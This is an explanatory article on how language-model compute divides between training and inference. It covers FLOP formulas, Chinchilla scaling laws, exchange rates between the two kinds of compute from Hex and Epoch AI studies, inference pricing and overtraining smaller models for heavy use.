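# Training compute and inference compute in language models: costs, trade-offs and capability gains

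## Compute spent before release and compute spent on each answer

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Building and running one takes an enormous amount of computation. Training compute is the computation that produces the model, and the developer pays for it once, however often people use the model. Inference compute is the computation that runs the finished model, and its cost recurs with every answer.

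Using more compute in either training or inference can improve a language model's performance. A developer can train a bigger model on more text. Alternatively, the same model can reason at length before answering or make many attempts at a problem. This adds nothing to costs before release but a good deal afterwards. Until 2024 developers got most of their gains from training. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, which scored higher on competition mathematics the more compute it used per question. Since then, how to divide spending between training and inference has been a practical question for anyone who builds or buys these systems, because the split determines what a capability costs, when the money is spent and who can afford it.

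### Tokens, parameters and FLOPs

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word.

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Most of them are stored in large tables of numbers called matrices. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token enters as a list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by several matrices and uses a step called attention to mix in information from earlier tokens. The network then outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network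 again. Each run is called a forward pass. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 forward passes in sequence, because each pass depends on the token from the previous one. The tokens in the user's prompt are all known from the start, so the network can process them together.

Compute is measured in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Nvidia's H100, a chip used for many large training runs, has a peak speed close to 10^15 FLOPs a second, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

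Training begins with pretraining, which runs the network over a huge body of existing text. At each position the network assigns a probability to the token that comes next in the text. The pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of that probability, so it falls toward zero as the probabilities approach one. A backward pass then computes how a small change in each parameter would change the loss, and the training program adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower it.

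Reinforcement learning (RL) comes later. The model generates complete attempts at tasks, called rollouts, a check marks each one as a success or a failure, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Generating text uses much of the RL compute. This is the same operation as inference, but it happens before release, and the developer pays for it once. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord makes the same distinction between RL during training, which gives a model more effective reasoning techniques, and inference during deployment, which lets it reason for longer.

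### The cost of a training run and the cost of a token

Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers takes one multiplication and one addition for each entry in the matrix. A forward pass therefore costs about two FLOPs per parameter for every token. Training adds the backward pass, which costs about twice as much again. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, derives the reason. In the backward pass every matrix needs two further multiplications, each as large as the one in the forward pass. One gives the change to the matrix's own parameters; the other gives the signal that the layer below needs for its own calculation. Two plus four makes six. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, then:

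- Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D FLOPs.
- Inference compute ≈ 2 × N FLOPs per token.

DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens in 2022. Training took 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12), or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs. According to Erben and colleagues, chips reach 20 to 60 per cent of their peak speed in training; at 40 per cent, a thousand H100s would need about 17 days for this run. Generating one token with the finished model takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOPs, about four trillion times fewer than training.

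Inference has used as much compute as training when 2N times the number of tokens processed equals 6ND. N cancels, so a model of any size reaches this point after processing 3D tokens, three times as many as it trained on. For Chinchilla that is 4.2 trillion tokens, or 8.4 billion answers if prompt and answer together come to 500 tokens. If the model also generates reasoning tokens, text in which it works through a problem before replying, and so processes 30 times as many tokens per answer, it reaches the same point after 280 million answers.

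### Where the approximations are only rough

The simple formula is accurate for ordinary training runs. Erben and colleagues checked it on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, where it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, about 6 per cent below the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. An independent method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved. The two methods usually agree and differ by at most a factor of two, even where analysts have to guess some of the inputs. Accuracy matters legally because the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOPs.

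For mixture-of-experts models, N in both formulas must be the number of active parameters. Each layer of such a model holds many alternative sub-networks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mixtral 8x7B as a worked example. The model has 47 billion parameters, of which about 13 billion are active for any one token, so using all 47 billion would overstate the compute 3.6 times. Memory must still hold all 47 billion. Newer models use a much smaller share of their experts for each token. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters and sends each token to 16 of 896 routed experts, according to *Kimi K3开放日*, the company's release text on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

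Long contexts cause a different error, because the 2N rule leaves out the arithmetic attention uses to compare each token with all the tokens before it. This arithmetic grows with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model gives its ratio to the rest as T/8W, where T is the length of the text in tokens and W is the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. At a width of about 8,000, the two amounts are equal at roughly 64,000 tokens. Kimi K3 accepts up to a million tokens. At that length, with the same width and standard attention, attention would need about 16 times as much arithmetic as everything the 2N rule counts, which gives designers a strong reason to look for forms of attention that need less.

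Even an exact FLOP count does not fix the cost, because a chip also has to fetch the parameters from memory. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, and every forward pass reads all of it. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the chip time per token, in the simplest case of one device and short texts, as the larger of two quantities:

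- Memory: pN / (kM), where p is the number of bytes per parameter, k the number of requests in a batch and M the memory bandwidth in bytes per second.
- Arithmetic: 2N / S, where S is the chip's speed in FLOPs per second.

A chip can use one read of the parameters for every request in a batch. When the batch is small, the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, and each token costs far more than an estimate based on its 2N FLOPs. Adding requests lowers the cost per token until computing takes as long as reading the parameters. Beyond that point, a bigger batch only makes each user wait longer. A provider with heavy, steady traffic can therefore run the same model at a lower cost per token than a provider with little traffic.

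### How to divide a training budget

The 6ND formula gives the price of a training run but leaves open how to split the budget between a bigger model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted their losses with one formula, on which most later work builds:

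L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the pretraining loss. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text can't be predicted with certainty. A/N^a is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the loss added by having a limited amount of training text. A, B, a and b are fitted constants. Because the compute budget fixes the product of N and D, a larger model has to train on less text. The loss is lowest when one per cent more parameters would reduce it exactly as much as one per cent more text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that this happens at about 20 training tokens per parameter.

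| Parameters | Training tokens | Training FLOPs | FLOPs per token at inference (2N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 1.2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^9 |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^10 |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5.8 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^11 |
| 280 billion | 5.9 trillion | 9.9 × 10^24 | 5.6 × 10^11 |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.3 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^12 |

The first three columns are estimates by Hoffmann and colleagues, and the last follows from the 2N rule. If D is 20N, training compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². Training compute therefore grows with the square of the model's size, while the compute needed for each token at inference grows only in proportion to size. Using 100 times as much training compute gives a model ten times as large, and every token it processes then takes ten times as much compute.

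Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a little over three times. The disagreement came partly from how Kaplan and colleagues ran their experiments. They used one fixed schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters, and measured losses partway through training. Those losses were higher than a run planned to stop at that point would have reached, so small amounts of text looked less useful than they were.

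Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size and cheaper to run, and it answered 67.6 per cent of the exam questions in the MMLU benchmark correctly, against Gopher's 60.0 per cent. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged that this was only one comparison at large scale, and other researchers have since criticised the wide error bars and the inconsistencies between the three methods behind the result. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the original data and found that the parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2 per cent, but refitting with each version of the counts still gave about 20 tokens per parameter. The best ratio drifted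 as compute budgets grew only when they deliberately introduced larger, systematic errors into the counts.

Researchers still use the rule. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), a study of mixture-of-experts designs, trained each of its models on about 20 tokens per active parameter. This ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't include the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that many developers deliberately train a small model on far more text than the rule recommends, because the result is cheaper to use.

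### Fixed cost, cost per use and price

If training takes F FLOPs, generating each answer takes c FLOPs and the model gives n answers over its lifetime, the average compute per answer is F/n + c. In the Chinchilla example, c is 7 × 10^13 FLOPs for 500 tokens. After a million answers, each answer's share of the training compute is 8,400 times its inference compute. After 84 billion answers, that share is a tenth of the inference compute. Someone who downloads and runs a model with published weights, such as Kimi K3, has to supply c but none of F. For widely used models, Erdil estimates that cumulative spending on inference is comparable to the cost of training, and in some cases higher.

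Customers see only a price, not F or c. It is usually quoted in dollars per million tokens, with a higher rate for output than for input because a model can process a prompt in parallel but has to generate its answer one token at a time. *Explaining inference cost* (Rijo, 2026) calculates the price of a request with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer at October 2026 rates. The request costs $0.00045 on Anthropic's Haiku 5.5, which charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. It costs about $0.009 on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which charges $2 and $10. If the Google model also generates 10,000 reasoning tokens, which providers bill as output although the user never sees them, the request costs about $0.11.

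The provider's cost can be well above or below such a price. It depends on how busy the machines are, since a chip that runs at a third of its capacity makes every answer about three times as expensive. It also includes much besides the model's arithmetic. Google calculated in 2025 that a median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours including idle machines, host processors and cooling, and 0.10 counting only the active chips. Some providers sell below cost, either to win customers or by accident. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its $200-a-month subscription because people used it more than expected. Others charge more than c to recover F. Prices are a better guide to cost where many companies compete to host the same open model. For two such Llama 3 models, Erdil estimated that the fastest hosts charged less than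 twice the cost of renting the chips.

### Reading a logarithmic compute axis

Charts of performance against compute usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as wide as the step from 10 to 100. A straight rising line on such a chart means that each equal gain in performance requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

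Suppose a model must use three times as much compute to score ten points higher on a test. Raising its score from 20 to 80 per cent then multiplies its compute by 3^6, or 729, and two thirds of the final amount goes on the last ten points. On a chart with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the line still climbs at an even rate. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay by Ord, warns that readers of OpenAI's charts for o1 and its successor o3 were mistaking such lines for healthy progress. They were used to charts with the logarithmic scale on the vertical axis, such as those for Moore's law (the decades-long doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), where exponential progress looks merely steady.

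A score cannot pass 100 per cent, so the full curve is S-shaped and only its middle, from roughly 20 to 80 per cent, looks straight. Comparing two systems also requires scores at the same compute. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, o3 scored far above o1, but the high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1. OpenAI published no results for the two at equal compute.

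Improvements to a system can change the line in several ways, some much more valuable than others. In the example above, cutting the compute for every run to a third shifts the line to the left and reduces the compute needed to reach 80 per cent from 729 units to 243. Doubling the slope, so that each ten-point gain takes √3 times as much compute instead of 3 times, reduces it to 27 units. Raising the level at which the curve flattens out matters even more if the old system could not have reached 80 per cent with any amount of compute.

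Training compute has the same kind of diminishing return. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, the loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so each tenfold increase in compute lowers the remaining loss by about 11 per cent. Since gains from both training and inference require multiplying the compute, they have to be compared by how many times more inference compute makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

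## How much inference can replace how much training

The exchange rate between training and inference compute is the factor by which inference compute must grow to keep performance unchanged after a given cut in training compute. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs 15 times as much inference compute to match the original, the exchange rate is 15 for a tenfold cut.

The trade-off can be drawn as a curve of equal performance, with training compute on the horizontal axis and inference compute per answer on the vertical axis, both logarithmic. The curve joins every point at which a system scores, say, 70 per cent on some test. Where it slopes down in a straight line, each tenfold cut in training compute multiplies the inference needed by the same factor, and the steeper the slope, the larger the factor. Over a wide enough range the curve looks like a letter L. It becomes vertical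 on the left because below some amount of training no amount of inference gets the model to 70 per cent. It becomes flat on the right because even a very well-trained model needs some compute to produce an answer.

### Hex

The cleanest measurement comes from the board game Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. He used AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns a game purely by playing against itself.

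AlphaZero suits the question because it uses compute both in training and in choosing moves during a match. Its network takes a position and suggests moves. A tree search then explores the moves and replies that could follow, running the network on each position it visits, and usually settles on a better move than the network's first suggestion. The network is trained on games played with the search. During a match, the size of the search can be adjusted, and a larger search uses more inference compute per move.

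Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks at different stages of training and played them against each other. He calculated Elo ratings from the results, in which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins. Until a player neared perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two games in three.

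Andy Jones measured the trade-off by taking snapshots of models trained on the 9 × 9 Hex board and letting them search trees of 1 to 512 positions, compared with 64 in training. He worked out the smallest combinations of training and test-time compute that reached each rating, and these fell on straight lines on logarithmic axes. At the same rating, ten times more training compute cut the compute needed during play by a factor of about 15, until the tree had shrunk to a single position.

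Jones had expected that a little test-time compute could replace much more training compute, and in absolute terms it can. Suppose a network took 10^16 FLOPs to train and uses 10^9 per move. Training it with a tenth of the compute saves 9 × 10^15 FLOPs, and the extra search needed to make up for this adds 1.4 × 10^10 to each move, so the player with less training uses less compute in total for about its first 640,000 moves. Jones's explanation is that a search has to find a good move only for the current position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

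Hex is very different from language modeling. It has exact rules, a clear winner and a ceiling at perfect play, and Jones's largest training runs used about 10^17 FLOPs, roughly one six-millionth of Chinchilla's. The training half of the relationship does hold in other games. Neumann and Gros found in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) that ratings also rise with the logarithm of training compute in Connect Four and Pentago.

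### Five techniques and their limits

*Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, collected estimates of this trade-off for five techniques, several of them in use with language models. The techniques are overtraining (training a small model well beyond 20 tokens per parameter), tree search, pruning (removing parameters that contribute little), repeated sampling (having the model make many attempts and using a check to select one) and chain of thought (having the model write out its reasoning).

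The ranges below come from the summary in Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, converted from orders of magnitude to multiples. The fourth column is the average exchange rate those ranges imply.

| Technique | Range in training compute | Range in inference compute | Inference equivalent to 10× training | Effect of larger scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 16× | 5× | 4× | None |
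| Tree search | 40× | 40× | 10× | Range vanishes near perfect performance |
| Pruning | about 10× | about 10× | about 10× | Range grows slightly |
| Repeated sampling, cheap check | 1,000× | 1,000,000× | 100× | Range grows |
| Repeated sampling, expensive check | 10× | 28× | 28× | None |
| Chain of thought | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Unknown |

Techniques for trading training compute against inference compute differ in both their range and their exchange rate. Repeated sampling has by far the widest range when answers take little compute to check, as with a program's automatic tests, but each tenfold cut in training compute requires a hundredfold increase in inference compute. Overtraining has a narrower range, but forgoing it replaces training with inference at a better rate. At most, a developer can use 16 times as much training compute to cut the inference compute per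 answer fivefold.

The table gives no figures for chain of thought because in 2023 a model either used it or didn't, with no way to adjust the amount. Reasoning models have since made the amount adjustable, so the table lacks figures for the technique that now matters most.

Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb was that a single technique saves about one order of magnitude of one kind of compute in exchange for "somewhat more than" one order of magnitude of the other. They thought combining techniques could extend the trade-off to two or three orders of magnitude, though they didn't expect the savings simply to add up. For instance, overtraining and pruning both reduce the number of parameters, so a developer who has done one gains less from the other.

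### 225 times or 1,000 times

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord writes that it takes roughly 1,000 times more inference to match the gain from 100 times more training. He cites both Jones and Epoch AI for this rate, which is steeper than the one Jones measured.

Jones's figure implies that a hundredfold increase in training compute is worth 225 times the test-time compute, not 1,000 times, because each tenfold increase is worth 15 times and 15 × 15 is 225. To reach 1,000, each tenfold increase would have to be worth about 32 times.

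The figure of 1,000 fits the other source much better. For repeated sampling with an expensive check, each tenfold increase in training is worth 28 times more inference, so a hundredfold increase is worth about 800 times more. A few months earlier, Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) had equated ten times more inference with 0.5 to 1 orders of magnitude more pretraining, again citing both works, and suggested 0.7 as a working value. At 0.7, a hundredfold increase in training is worth about 720 times more inference, and the full range gives 100 to 10,000 times. Jones's result corresponds to 0.85. So 1,000 is a reasonable round number for the middle of the literature, but it is more than four times too high as a report of Jones's result.

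The gap between Jones's and Ord's rates widens as the increase in training grows. Replacing a thousandfold increase in training takes about 3,400 times as much inference at Jones's rate and about 32,000 times as much at Ord's. The difference also affects any estimate that relies on the rate, including Ord's own estimate of what reinforcement learning is worth. One of his worries in the Forethought essay was that a model trained with 10^24 FLOPs, below the compute thresholds in current regulation, might match a 10^27 model if someone scaled its inference by 10,000. At Jones's rate it would match a model slightly above 10^27, but at the rate for repeated sampling when checking answers takes little compute, it would match only a 10^26 model.

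### The cheapest way to divide the compute

The exchange rate also determines how much of a total budget should go to each kind of compute. Suppose that performance equals

a log T + b log I

where T is training compute, I is inference compute per query, and a and b are constants. This is the algebraic form of a straight line of equal performance. Jones's ratings roughly follow it, and Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, derived the same straight-line relation between accuracy and the logarithm of compute from a theoretical model of reasoning. If the model answers Q queries in its lifetime, total compute is T + QI.

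Now raise T by one per cent. That adds 0.01T to the total. Performance stays where it was if I falls by a/b per cent, which saves 0.01 × (a/b) × QI. The change is worth making as long as the saving is larger than the cost, and at the cheapest point the two are equal:

T / (QI) = a/b

In Hex, multiplying T by 10 improves performance as much as multiplying I by 15, so a log 10 = b log 15, and a/b is about 1.18. Training should therefore take 54 per cent of lifetime compute and inference 46 per cent. Ord's rate would make it 60 and 40. The gap between exchange rates of 225 and 1,000 has little effect on the split, because the split depends on the logarithm of the rate. Even at the extremes in the table, training's share is 37 per cent for overtraining and 67 per cent for repeated sampling with a check that takes little compute.

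Although the ratio does not depend on Q, the amounts of training and inference compute do. If Hex's rate holds and a developer expects ten times as many queries, the cheapest response is to train with 2.9 times as much compute and cut the compute per query by a factor of 3.5. The training and inference bills then both rise 2.9-fold, whereas the inference bill would rise tenfold if the developer changed nothing.

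Epoch AI reached the same formula and concluded that AI developers should spend comparable amounts on training and on running models. In its example, a laboratory uses 1 zettaFLOP (10^21 FLOPs) for training and 100 for inference. If a tenfold increase in one makes up for a tenfold cut in the other, the laboratory can use 10 for each and deliver the same quality with a fifth of the compute. At that one-for-one rate, spending twice as much on inference as on training costs only 6 per cent more than necessary, while spending ten times as much on one as on the other costs 74 per cent more. The best split would be as uneven as ten to one only if the rate were far outside the range in the table.

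Some evidence suggested that companies were already near an even split of compute between training and inference. Altman had said that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Training a model on the order of 10 trillion tokens, each of which takes three times as much compute as an inference token, uses about as much compute as generating 30 trillion tokens. This is only a rough check, because it assumes a single model served all the traffic.

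In another essay, Epoch AI models output as proportional to I × T^c, where I now means all inference compute, T is training compute, and c is the number of orders of magnitude of inference compute that one order of magnitude of training compute replaces. When c is near 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output, because twice as many copies of the model can run and each does twice as much with its compute.

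The parity argument holds only if further training would let the developer reach the same performance with less inference. If usage is so heavy that a developer has already applied every technique for making answers cheaper, further training saves nothing and inference takes up most of the budget. Hex has an exact limit of this kind, because a search tree can't have fewer than one position. Epoch AI thinks its conclusion is most likely to fail because techniques run out. It also concedes that developers can't predict demand precisely, and that compute bought later is cheaper than compute bought up front, which favours inference.

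### Tasks that more inference does not reach

On difficult tasks, the curve becomes vertical at the other end of the L. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell et al., 2024) tested the trade-off on maths questions. It compared a language model that used extra inference to search among candidate answers or revise them with a model that had about 14 times as many parameters and answered once.

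"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" compares a smaller and a larger model with the same total FLOPs, so the smaller model can use at inference whatever it saved in training. The compute available per answer depends on R, the number of tokens the model will generate in use divided by the number it trained on. If the larger model is M times the size of the smaller one, the smaller model can multiply its inference compute by M + 3(M − 1)/R. With M at about 14, that factor is about 258 when R is 0.16, 63 when R is 0.79, and 16 when R is 22, which is barely more than the larger model uses anyway.

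The smaller model with extra inference generally won with light use or on easy and medium questions, while the larger model won with heavy use or on the hardest questions. Snell and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of compute are not exchangeable one for one, and reported that all their inference methods gave only small gains on hard problems. Their comparison favored the smaller model in one respect, because the larger one got no extra inference. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds the same pattern mathematically, using a simplified model that draws many candidate answers and selects the best. Drawing more candidates beats more training when the judge is accurate and the task is easy enough, and the advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

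Larger token budgets have since raised the limit but not removed it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, gave models from OpenAI and Anthropic up to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the test. On FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems, increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, although with only 12 problems the uncertainty was nearly as large as the gain. The two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the newer ones mostly kept improving.

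On the medical test HealthBench, the scores of all six models levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and using 600 times as many tokens added only 0.3 points. For these models, that gain is too small to give a rate at which inference can replace training.

McFadyen and colleagues also examined how newer models improved on older ones, counting a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate attempts. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six of the tests compared, and on FrontierMath and a set of hacking challenges the gains were largest among the hardest tasks. Token savings on tasks already within reach were less consistent. So a developer with an older model could not, in general, have matched the newer model's results by using more tokens, at least with the simple methods in the study. The comparison can't give an exchange rate between training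 and inference FLOPs, because successive models differ in their training data and methods as well as in training compute, and a better way of using the same tokens might get an older model further.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds a strong version of the view that inference depends on what a model learned in training. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he describes most other AI techniques as "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki has unusually good access to the evidence, and his judgement fits the plateaus, but it doesn't establish how far those techniques can take a trained model.

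In the formula for the best split, b is close to zero for a task beyond the model's reach. As b approaches zero, a/b grows without limit, so the budget should go to training. Because one model serves tasks of every difficulty, the split that is cheapest overall will be wrong for many of them.

### Rates that change with scale and task

The rate at which inference compute can replace training compute varies even on the sloping part of the curve. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) gives the most recent estimate for language models. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it during a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. He grouped models by training compute and compared how many tokens each group needed to score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science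 test. Models trained with around 10^25 FLOPs needed 111,300 tokens, while those trained with around 10^24 needed 1.6 million.

He reports that it takes 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference to replace one of training, which is a factor of 25. His own token counts give a factor of 14, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, which is almost exactly Jones's rate.

The agreement is partly luck, because Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens and Jones counted compute. A model trained with a tenth of the FLOPs is usually smaller, so each token it generates takes less compute. If both groups of models had followed the rule of 20 training tokens per parameter, the models trained with less compute would have about a third as many parameters, and generating 14 times as many tokens would take only about 4.5 times as many FLOPs. Each group also includes models of different ages, so some of the apparent effect of training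 compute may come from better training methods.

His comparison of two open-weight OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, avoids the age problem because they came out on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train and scored higher at every token budget. On SciCode, a scientific programming test, it gained about five times as much from each extra token as the smaller model did. On tau2-bench the smaller model gained more, so a single exchange rate between training and inference compute for the pair would be wrong on both tests.

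The rate also changes with scale. *There Is No Free Loop* (2026) studies models that run some of their layers more than once for every token, which increases the compute needed for training and for every answer. At 150 million training tokens, an otherwise identical model without the loop needed only 0.90 times as much text to match the looped model. It needed 1.10 times as much at 1.5 billion tokens and 1.18 times as much at 5 billion. Looping multiplies training FLOPs by about 1.16 and training time by about 1.19, so at 5 billion tokens the saving in text roughly offset the extra training compute, but not the extra inference compute. Measurements at only the smallest scale would have suggested that looping was a loss.

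## Choosing a model's size when its use is known in advance

A developer who can estimate how heavily people will use a model can choose its size accordingly. Training on about 20 tokens per parameter takes the least compute to reach a given pretraining loss. An overtrained model, which is trained on more tokens per parameter than this, can reach the same loss with fewer parameters, so it takes less compute to run.

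Making a model slightly smaller than the size that minimizes training compute for a given loss adds very little training compute. Training compute changes very slowly near its minimum, while inference compute falls in proportion to the model's size. By the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, cutting a 13-billion-parameter model by a tenth, and adding enough text to keep the loss the same, increases training compute by less than half a per cent and reduces the compute for each answer by a tenth. Further cuts add increasing amounts of training compute, so how far to go depends on the expected use.

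### Adding expected use to the training bill

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, worked out how far. They fix the quality of the model, measured by its pretraining loss, and look for the size N and the number of training tokens D that minimise

6ND + 2NU

where U is the number of tokens, in prompts and answers together, that the model will process in its lifetime.

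Adding parameters raises both training and inference compute, while adding training text raises only training compute. The total compute needed to reach a given loss is therefore lowest when one per cent more parameters lowers the loss 1 + U/(3D) times as much as one per cent more text does. If nobody uses the model, this factor is 1 and the result matches that of Hoffmann and colleagues. If inference uses as much compute as training, the factor is 2. The equations have no general analytic solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved them numerically.

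The main example in "Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal" is a developer who plans to train a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model of the same quality instead saves 1.7 × 10^22 FLOPs, or 17 per cent of the total compute for training and inference. By the formula the paper uses, the larger model needs 577 billion training tokens and the smaller one about 1.24 trillion. The smaller model therefore takes 16 per cent more compute to train but 46 per cent less to run. It uses less compute overall after processing about 600 billion tokens, less than a third of the expected demand.

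The table gives more cases. The three models in each row have the same loss, and each entry lists parameters, then training tokens, in millions (M), billions (B) or trillions (T). Under the fitted formula, the model that takes the least compute to train has 27 to 61 training tokens per parameter, above the rule of thumb of 20.

| Tokens processed in use | Cheapest to train | Least total compute | Compute saved | Least total cost | Cost saved |
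|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50B | 1B, 27.4B | 633M, 46.8B | 9.1% | 327M, 152B | 50% |
| 200B | 7B, 276B | 5.4B, 367B | 2.6% | 2.9B, 929B | 34% |
| 1T | 13B, 577B | 8.3B, 967B | 8.5% | 4.3B, 3.1T | 49% |
| 5T | 30B, 1.56T | 16.4B, 3.27T | 16% | 8.6B, 12.1T | 58% |
| 10T | 70B, 4.26T | 41.6B, 7.92T | 12% | 21.5B, 27T | 54% |

The savings in dollars are much larger than the savings in FLOPs because chips do far less useful arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train. Sardana and colleagues assumed that chips reach 50 per cent of their peak speed when training or reading prompts, but only 1 per cent when generating answers. On those assumptions, a developer who trains a 70-billion-parameter model without considering inference, and then serves 2 trillion tokens, uses only 1.3 per cent more FLOPs than necessary but spends 36 per cent more money. A provider that handles many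 requests in one batch runs its chips at more than 1 per cent of peak speed, so its best model size probably lies between those in the two columns.

The calculation needs only a very rough forecast of lifetime use, although Bian, Yan and Venkataraman (2025), in *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models*, call it impractical because it needs a forecast. If the developer in the example trains the 7-billion-parameter model and demand turns out to be a tenth of the forecast, the total compute is 9 per cent higher than with the 13-billion-parameter model. If demand is ten times the forecast, the total is 41 per cent lower than with the larger model. A developer who is unsure should therefore lean toward the smaller model.

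### How long a small model keeps improving

Some of the models in the table are far outside the range of Hoffmann and colleagues' data. They trained almost no models on more than about 100 tokens per parameter, whereas the 8.6-billion-parameter model in the fourth row would be trained on about 1,400. In their formula, more text always helps. Harm de Vries had suggested that it eventually stops helping, and that a model below about 30 per cent of the usual size could never match one of the usual size.

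Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. As the amount of text grew, the loss kept falling and average scores on a large set of language and knowledge tests rose, with no sign of a limit. However, they trained only the smallest model on as many as 10,000 tokens per parameter. They trained the 2.5-billion-parameter model on at most 500, and the 6-billion-parameter model only once, on 20.

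The loss also fell more slowly than the formula predicts. When Sardana and colleagues refitted the formula to their own data, adding progressively longer runs, the predicted benefit of extra text shrank. A fit to ordinary training runs therefore makes overtraining look better than it is. The 7-billion-parameter model in the example has little margin for error. Its 17 per cent saving would disappear if it needed 1.64 trillion training tokens instead of 1.24 trillion, about a third more.

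Developers overtrain their smaller models. Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter, and Google trained Gemma 2 9B on 8 trillion, about 890 per parameter.

### Several attempts at each question

Sardana and colleagues assume that the model answers each request once. Repeated sampling gives small models a further advantage, because the same inference budget buys more attempts. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, include the number of attempts, k, in what they call Train-to-Test scaling laws. They look for the N, D and k that give the lowest loss within two budgets:

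- Training: 6ND may not exceed a fixed number of FLOPs.
- Inference: 2Nk may not exceed a fixed number of FLOPs, counted per token of answer.

For their forecasts, Roberts and colleagues set the inference budget at 140 billion FLOPs, enough for one forward pass through a model with 70 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model uses 14 billion FLOPs per pass, so it can make ten attempts with the same compute, and a 700-million-parameter model can make a hundred.

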